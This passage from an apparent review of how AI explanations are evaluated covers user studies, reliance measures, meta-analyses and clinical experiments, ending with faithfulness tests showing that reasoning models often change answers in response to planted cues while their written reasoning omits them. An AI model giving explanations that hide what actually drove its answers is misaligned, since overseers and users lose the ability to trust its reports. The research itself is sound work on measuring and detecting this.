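| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Path of edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result, and neither of these would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The prototype method is also a model in its own right, so we can learn little from its result about explaining an existing black box. But the test could also have missed useful improvements from several of the other explanations, because the margins of error ranged from 8 to 13 points either way.

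In one of the failures, the model had classified a review as positive, and Anchor's rule consisted of the single word "bittersweet". The changed review said "teary" instead. The rule indicated that "bittersweet" was sufficient for a positive classification, but not whether the classification depended on it, so it didn't help participants predict what the model would do without the word.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that the same people had always predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. They assigned each participant to a single condition. They collected data from 1,150 people online and kept 723 after screening, or about 30 for each of eight conditions on each of three image tasks. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different attribution method, and one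 saw no explanations. The last group saw maps of the visually striking parts of the image, made without the model, to check whether having something extra to look at was enough to make people pay more attention.

Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new images without explanations, and did this three times. They could look back at the examples they had studied, which Hase and Bansal's participants could not. Colin and colleagues scored each method as:

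utility = accuracy after studying explanations / accuracy after studying the same examples without them

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
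| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people predict a model's answers on three tasks. In the first, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. GradCAM raised the average accuracy of people's predictions from about 62% to 82%, and Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. In the second, which used two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped. None of the methods helped in the third, where the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. For example, a heatmap that marks the ears of both foxes doesn't show which ear shape leads the model to answer "kit fox".

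They also compared utility with each method's score on a deletion test and found a weak, perhaps negative, relationship. This is a good reason not to use deletion scores to predict whether an explanation will help people. It doesn't show that faithfulness is useless to people, because the comparison covered only six methods and deletion tests without retraining are a doubtful measure of faithfulness.

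### When people can see the whole model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people the model itself, so there was no separate explanation that could be unfaithful to it. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box. All participants saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices.

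In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its prices. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model did worst of the four groups, worse even than people who saw a black box, so a complete and accurate account of a model can evidently contain too much information for people to use.

The experiment also tested whether people noticed when the model's price was far off. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The result held when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. The difference essentially disappeared in the fourth experiment, when the team pointed out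 that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from its odd layout. However, the effect was clear for only one of the two unusual apartments.

### Finding defective models

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw images with the model's predictions and a heatmap from one of three attribution methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The normal model received median ratings of 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. A model trained on wrong labels received median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, in the same order.

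Participants overwhelmingly said that they had rejected the model because of its predictions, so their rejection is not good evidence that the heatmaps helped. They gave the same reason for rejecting a model whose last layer the researchers had reset to random weights. The heatmaps seem to have mattered more for a model that relied on the background, since most participants said that its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected. That model's median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, but some participants still recommended it.

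The experiment compared attribution methods with one another but had no condition with predictions alone, so it can't establish how much the heatmaps contributed. Adebayo and colleagues' larger 2022 experiment on planted cues included a group with no explanations. They also note that people may rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about. A loan officer can't see from an application whether the applicant would have repaid, so that task differs from telling a poodle from a beagle, which most people can do by sight.

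Asking participants to identify the fault would also make it harder for them to succeed using only the model's predictions. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked which of a model's concepts were spurious. The study had only six sessions, so it is better evidence that people can do the task than of how well they generally do it.

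### Why ratings are not enough

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is much easier than testing whether they do. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), for example, asked 17 people recruited through personal contacts which of two kinds of explanation they preferred for the behaviour of a smart home. Such answers can help a designer, but they are not evidence of understanding. The attribution (0.40, 0.40, 0.15) is easy to read, but someone could feel sure they understood the loan model and still wrongly expect approval after fixing only income and credit history.

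Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in the chance of a correct prediction of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for the film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the income data. These ranges allow for a modest link, but nobody could use the ratings to tell which explanations helped participants predict. The composite explanations were among the best rated but didn't clearly improve predictions.

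*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings across two tasks. Both used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a given percentage. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

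| Result | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preferences and trust both reversed between the tasks. In the real task, people preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's errors. They said they understood the AI's recommendations equally well with both explanations, despite the 15-point difference in accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues think the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making a real decision can avoid that effort. Thinking aloud also demands attention, and when 11 other people did the real task that way, 8 preferred the explanation that showed similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task.

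This is strong evidence against relying on preferences, and Buçinca and colleagues obtained the same main results when they repeated both experiments. It is weaker evidence against simulation tests in general, because participants saw the explanation during the test and also knew the correct fat content. The AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always assumed it would be right would have scored about 75%, well above the actual 64%. A balanced test with hidden explanations might have separated the two kinds of explanation. Even then, a good result would show only that people can learn from an explanation when they study it, and they might not study it at work.

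Doctors' opinions can also differ from their performance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions were more often linked to better perceptions of the AI, but their relationship with clinicians' decisions was less clear.

It is still worth asking people to rate their own understanding as well as testing it. Participants in a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, recommended measuring both, as Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus*. People may use the model too much if they feel more certain than their predictions justify, or too little if they feel less certain.

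### Choices that decide what a study can show

A comparison group without explanations shows how much people learn from the examples alone. A second group with uninformative explanations shows whether extra material changes people's effort. Colin and colleagues conclude from their second comparison that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but this slightly overstates the result, because the uninformative maps scored 1.02 on the leaves. For the loan model, an evaluator could give the second group the same three attributions in random order.

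A study can test the same people with and without explanations, or assign different people to each condition. Testing the same people takes fewer participants because differences in ability cancel out, but they may improve with practice. Stumpf and colleagues suggest testing understanding before and after people see explanations. This works best with a control group that takes both tests and never sees an explanation.

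Lay people are suitable participants for testing a letter to loan applicants, but less suitable for testing a heatmap meant for radiologists, who know what a scan should look like and may answer from that knowledge. But experts are scarce. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias and require at least 20 for the lowest risk rating, though they admit these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

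**People and items.** If each person answers m questions, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

people = N × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

N is the number of answers needed if all were independent, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, N is about 353. If each person answers 20 questions and ρ is 0.05, that means 35 people per group. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 143 people per group. Even with unlimited questions per person, detecting the ten-point rise would take 18 people per group. By this calculation, Colin and colleagues' groups of about 30 were nearly large enough to detect ten-point effects but far too small to detect five-point ones.

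Adding participants doesn't make up for having few test items either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had thousands of participants, yet their finding about bad prices depends on one strange apartment. Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing each question separately, since an average can hide that people failed the only hard one. In a test on the loan model, the hard question would be the one about repairing income and history.

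**Preregistration.** Researchers who publish their hypotheses before collecting data can't later present a chance result as one they predicted. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues didn't predict which group would correct bad prices best in their first experiment. They preregistered the surprising result as a prediction for their second experiment, which replicated it. Nava Tintarev pointed out at the Dagstuhl seminar that few researchers in explainable AI repeat experiments, either their own or other people's.

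### Language models in place of participants

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now ask a language model to make the predictions. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by giving four language models descriptions of a text classifier, with or without explanations, and asking them to predict its outputs. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts.

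The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets with no explanations and no examples of the classifier's outputs. Always giving the true label would score 0.5, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts misled them. Explanations added little for three of the models and made the fourth worse. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one explanation associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed words such as "professor" and "scholarship" as evidence that someone was not a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with either explanation. Explicitly telling the language models to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

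An earlier remedy was to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that a language model couldn't solve the task on its own. Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations that reveal what the labels stand for. They created an explanation that consisted only of the name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real concept-based explanation they tested. They recommend including such an explanation as a control, using several language models, and choosing tasks that the models can't already solve.

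The language models in these experiments were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, but stronger ones would not necessarily give a definitive answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models of very different strength to judge explanations that other models gave of their own behaviour. After training to explain themselves, the models gave explanations that helped the weak judges and hurt the strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. Whether the training appeared to work therefore depended on the judge.

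A language model also can't show how people will cope with an explanation. It doesn't skip the second paragraph of a refusal letter as a person might, and its performance doesn't show whether eight coefficients will distract someone from a detail such as a third bathroom. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human participants and language models, so researchers can compare their results. Until such comparisons show close agreement for a particular task and kind of explanation, language models are best used for pilot work. A lender could use one to find ambiguous wording in fifty drafts of a letter, then test the best two on people who have applied for loans.

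## Testing whether people make better decisions

A loan officer who can predict the model's outputs may still make poor lending decisions. The officer has to judge whether an applicant will repay, and understanding the model helps only if the officer can better tell when to follow it and when to overrule it. An evaluator can test this only on cases with a known right answer. For a lender, those are past applicants who received loans, because nobody knows whether the refused ones would have repaid.

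### Three groups

To isolate the effect of an explanation, the evaluator gives the same cases to three groups:

1. people who decide alone
2. people who see the model's advice
3. people who see the model's advice and an explanation of it

The difference in scores between the first two groups is the effect of the advice, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. The model's own score is also useful, since it shows whether the people add anything. Some of the advice must be wrong, because if the model were always right, the best policy would be to accept everything, and any explanation that made people more compliant would look like a success.

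Suppose loan officers decide 70 of 100 cases correctly on their own, 76 with a model's advice, and 79 with advice and explanations. An evaluator who didn't test advice alone would credit the explanations with all nine extra correct decisions, although six came from the advice.

The error can be much larger in real experiments. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 students difficult puzzles in which they had to find the missing picture in a grid. Students working alone got 24.6% right. Four other groups saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Comparing students who saw explanations only with those working alone would have shown a gain of at least 28.9 points,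 nearly all of it due to the AI's answer.

In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer each puzzle first without help, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing the explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer, but the explanation didn't improve it further (48.8%). The explanation did make the students more confident. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 without help, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

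### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Measuring only the accuracy of people's decisions can miss a change in any of these.

Suppose the model advising the loan officers is right on 80 of the 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, the officers accept 85% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right advice and 85% of the wrong advice.

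| Outcome | Advice alone | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 8 | 3 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 79 |
| Share of the model's errors caught | 40% | 15% |

Accuracy rises by three points even though the officers catch far fewer of the model's errors. This trade-off would be bad if the officers were there to catch those errors. Both groups also score below the model, which would get 80 right on its own.

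The general formula for a yes-or-no task is:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the share of cases on which the model is right, a is the share of right advice that people accept, and b is the share of wrong advice they accept. In the example, a rises by 10 points and b by 25, so people's accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 3 points. If the model were right on only 60% of cases, the same behaviour would lower their accuracy from 67% to 63%. Their accuracy would not change if the model were right on about 71% of cases.

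The difference a − b measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. In the example it falls from 25 points to 10, so the officers have become more willing to accept advice but worse at judging it. Someone who accepted all the advice, or decided by tossing a coin, would score zero.

These measures still can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. An officer who would have approved an applicant anyway isn't relying on a model that also recommends approval. Many researchers therefore ask people for a first answer, show them the advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used a design of this kind. It makes two further measures possible, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

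- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer

Suppose the officers' first answers are right in 60 of the 80 cases with right advice and 10 of the 20 with wrong advice, and that they never abandon an answer the model agrees with. To reach the totals in the table, the group without explanations must switch to the right answer in 8 of the 20 cases where only the model was right at first, and keep the right answer in 8 of the 10 where only the officers were. The group with explanations must switch in 16 of those 20 cases and keep the right answer in 3 of those 10. Relative AI reliance therefore rises from 40% to 80%, and relative self-reliance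 falls from 80% to 30%.

The officers' first answers also change how we should read the overreliance figures. Without explanations, the officers accepted wrong advice 12 times, but in 10 of those cases they had already made the same mistake. The advice therefore misled them only twice, compared with seven times when they had explanations.

Asking for a first answer makes people think about the case before they see the advice, and Raees and Papangelis list forcing people to think as one of the few measures that have improved reliance. An experiment that asks for a first answer may therefore underestimate overreliance in an office where the advice appears as soon as someone opens the file. They also found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowdworkers, and that seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

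### What the combined experiments show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, different people received different kinds of support, and Haag could score each decision as right or wrong. The effect sizes are standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores.

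| Advice with explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

An effect of 0.09 is very small. In an experiment on used-car prices in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. With that spread, an effect of 0.09 would be about one percentage point, and an effect of 0.52 would be about six.

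Even the one-point improvement from adding explanations is uncertain. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws in its design or reporting that could distort the result, such as failing to explain how participants were assigned to groups. Explanations improved on advice alone by 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The last figure is not well established because only four studies had a high risk. Without those four studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15 (p = .06), and the low-risk studies on their own don't show a clear benefit.

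The average could combine explanations that work well with others that do harm. Haag found some variation between studies, but most of it came from five unusual results, and removing them left the average at 0.10. The type of explanation didn't account for the variation either. The effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Because Haag's outcome was accuracy, the meta-analysis can't show whether people used the advice more wisely or just accepted more of it, as the loan officers in the invented example did.

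In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used a stricter test. They compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The loan officers with explanations fail this test, since they score 79 and the model scores 80. The average combination in the 74 studies they analysed also failed. Combinations tended to do better than either the people or the AI alone when the people were better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations made no clear difference to how well the combinations did.

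In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this result reflects how researchers run their experiments. They recoded all 74 studies and found that participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice. Only 10 of the studies told participants which decisions had been right. Without that feedback, people have little chance to learn when an AI is unreliable or what its explanations look like when it is wrong.

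When people had explanations but there was no feedback, the person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone (an effect of −0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the effect was +0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. When people had no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. The evidence supports this as a hypothesis worth testing. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, although the pattern remained after Berger and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. The difference between explanations with and without feedback is better supported than the claim that,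 with explanations and feedback, a person and an AI together outperform either alone. The estimate behind that claim is positive, but it comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero.

Feedback also has to be available. Berger and colleagues note that it helps less when it is noisy or late. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether the refused applicants would have. A lender could still train its officers on old loans with known outcomes before they start using the model.

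### Experiments with doctors

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images with an AI's advice. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with the advice and an explanation that named the visual features pointing to the diagnosis and outlined them on the image.

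Diagnostic accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013). On 16 images, that is an average of less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The explanations always came second, so the design can't separate their effect from the effect of practice. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, which makes it less likely that the dermatologists recognised the lesions. But the dermatologists could have become more used to the task without remembering any image. Giving half of them the explanations first would have dealt with this problem. The experiment also had no phase without advice, so it can't show how much the AI itself helped.

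The dermatologists may also have followed the AI a little more. Among the 753 cases that Chanda and colleagues used to compare eye movements, the number in which the dermatologists agreed with the AI rose from 644 to 658. Since the AI was right more often than the average dermatologist, the extra agreement could account for part of the gain.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design. It randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The other three each saw output from the language model GPT-4 in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

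| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column gives a range where the figure depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Only the step-by-step argument produced a statistically significant gain. It was also 7.2 points better than the diagnosis alone (p = .040), a much larger benefit than the average in Haag's meta-analysis.

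Part of that benefit probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers and raised its score from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases. Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this difference in two ways. The step-by-step group kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this analysis drops cases where the support may have mattered most.

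Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their figures on accepted errors don't clearly support this, because radiologists accepted about as many wrong diagnoses with the step-by-step argument as with the diagnosis alone. They accepted far more with the list of five, usually choosing its first entry even when it was wrong, although listing alternatives is normal medical practice and might be expected to encourage doubt.

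In the wider literature on medical images, Ud Din and colleagues found several studies that linked explanations based on examples or medical concepts to better decisions. The dermatologists' explanations were based on medical concepts. The studies they found often had few participants, and Haag found no reliable difference between types of explanation, so the evidence for preferring one type is still weak.

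### Following more or judging better

An experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows how explanations can raise accuracy without improving judgement. They asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI had assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment. Others also saw the two separate assessments, written explanations, or both.

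| Participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All of these | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by about five points from the first row to the last, while participants caught fewer of the AI's errors. The difference a − b rose only from about 12 points to 13. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 56% in both rows. The extra information mostly led people to accept more advice, which raised accuracy because the AI was better at the task than they were.

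Showing the separate assessments changed people's decisions only when the assessments agreed with each other. In those cases, it raised the acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was no reason to trust the AI more, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants couldn't have discovered this, because they received no feedback.

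The written explanations had a weaker effect on error-catching. Overall, people who saw explanations rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who didn't. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the explanations helped people spot errors.

Cohen and colleagues' study of visual puzzles found a larger apparent harm, but it compared explanations with probabilities, not with advice alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding an explanation. When the AI was wrong, students who saw a language model's explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probabilities. Each group had 20 students, and the AI gave each student four wrong answers, so the difference is between 13 correct answers and 30. The differences among the four groups with AI support were not quite significant (p = .055).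 The two groups also received advice from different AI models, and one model's errors could have been easier to notice than the other's.

The same researchers found a clear benefit on another task. They gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right on six of them. Here "errors corrected" means that the student rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one:

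| Students saw | Right advice accepted | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, students accepted more of the AI's correct advice and also corrected more of its errors. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone, so greater compliance can't explain why they outperformed it.

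The study by Cohen and colleagues needs to be replicated, though, because each group had only 20 students and all the evidence about errors comes from four questions. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. The study had no group without advice. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

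An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Cohen and colleagues warn that fluent but incorrect explanations can hide an AI's mistakes, citing *Don't be fooled* (2025), an earlier paper by Spitzer and others on the "misinformation effect" of explanations. In the radiology experiment, whether the explanation was correct had only a limited effect on whether radiologists accepted the diagnosis. When the first diagnosis on the list of five was wrong, they accepted it 80.0% of the time if the explanation was also wrong, compared with 63.3% if the explanation was correct.

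An evaluator should assess the advice and the explanation separately. Either can be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of case. Right advice with a wrong explanation is easy to overlook because the decision may turn out well. But a loan officer who is wrongly told that a short credit history caused a refusal could apply that false rule to the next applicant. To detect this, the evaluator can end by testing the officers on new cases without the model.

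### Making advice cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) proposes that explanations improve decisions when they help people verify the advice, which may be why explanations helped with the LSAT questions and not with the car prices. Checking takes effort, and Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain from a correct answer. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

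Suppose the loan model recommends refusing an application because of low income, and the explanation gives the income figure it used, £2,400 a year. The officer can compare this with a payslip and see that someone entered a monthly salary as an annual one. This check takes a minute, whereas reviewing the whole application might take twenty. The Shapley values of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.15 accurately describe the same model's score, but the officer can't check them against the payslip, and they aren't evidence of whether the applicant will repay.

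The LSAT result fits this hypothesis. An LSAT question contains everything needed to judge its argument, so a reader can check the explanation for errors line by line. In the visual puzzles, students had to translate a verbal description back into shapes and positions, which may have been as hard as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the difference. Mishra and colleagues offer this hypothesis to explain their own result, since their explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict without adding any evidence about the car.

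Other results fit this account less well. A reader should be able to check an expert's written argument about as easily as a language model's, yet the experts' explanations raised LSAT accuracy by 7 points and the language model's by 24. The radiologists could compare the step-by-step argument with the scan, but they accepted about as many wrong diagnoses as they did without it. The argument may have been no easier to check than the diagnosis, or the radiologists may not have tried to check it. We can't tell which, because none of the experiments measured how much effort checking took. Cohen and colleagues' two tasks also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the kind of errors, any of which could explain why the results differed.

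Making one kind of check very easy also carries a risk. An officer who always compares the income figure with the payslip may stop looking for problems the explanation doesn't mention. Similarly, the people who studied a pricing model's coefficients tended to miss an apartment's odd layout.

A direct test would keep the advice and the explanation the same and change only how easy the advice is to check. Half the loan officers could see the payslip beside the income figure, and the other half would have to request it and wait. If the hypothesis is right, the first group should reject more of the wrong advice and still accept as much of the right advice. The test should also include some errors that officers can't detect from the payslip, such as overestimating the risk of lending to people in a particular occupation, to find out whether they catch fewer of those.

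## Judging the explanations that language models give of themselves

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application, makes the decision and writes the refusal letter. The letter is a self-explanation because the system that made the decision also wrote the reasons for it. It will read well whether or not those reasons are true, because language models learn to produce likely text, and high debt is a likely reason for a refusal letter to give.

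Researchers have devised tests that compare a language model's explanation with the model's behavior. Evaluators can't directly apply the earlier removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because those need a list of features to remove, and a sentence such as "your finances do not yet support this loan" doesn't contain one.

### Before the answer or after it

The lender's model could decide first and then write the letter, or it could write out its reasoning step by step and then decide. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce it at length.

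A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so an explanation can influence the answer only if it is written first. In the radiologist experiment, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering changed some of its diagnoses. But such reasoning may still leave out something that affected the answer, or the model might have given the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote.

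### Inserting a cue

The best-known test plants a reason that the evaluator knows about:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Count how often the explanation acknowledges the cue.

For the lender, the cue could be a note in the file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If adding the note changes the decision from approval to refusal and the letter mentions only debt, the letter has left out a cause of the decision.

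Turpin and colleagues produced the first well-known result in 2023. They suggested an answer in the question, or gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned them in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

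In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included it 25% of the time and that of DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

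Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of cue, always pointing to a wrong answer. The five kinds of text cue changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models' reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained little of the variation.

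DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's cues were more explicit, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The judge may also have applied a looser standard, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It scored the same 10,276 cases again with a combined method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent any case without one to a panel of three language models:

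| Cue | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
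| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. A model might write that the professor favours B, say that it will check for itself, and then argue for B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The choice of method can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the combined method but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. A published acknowledgement rate therefore means little unless we know how the evaluator defined an acknowledgement.

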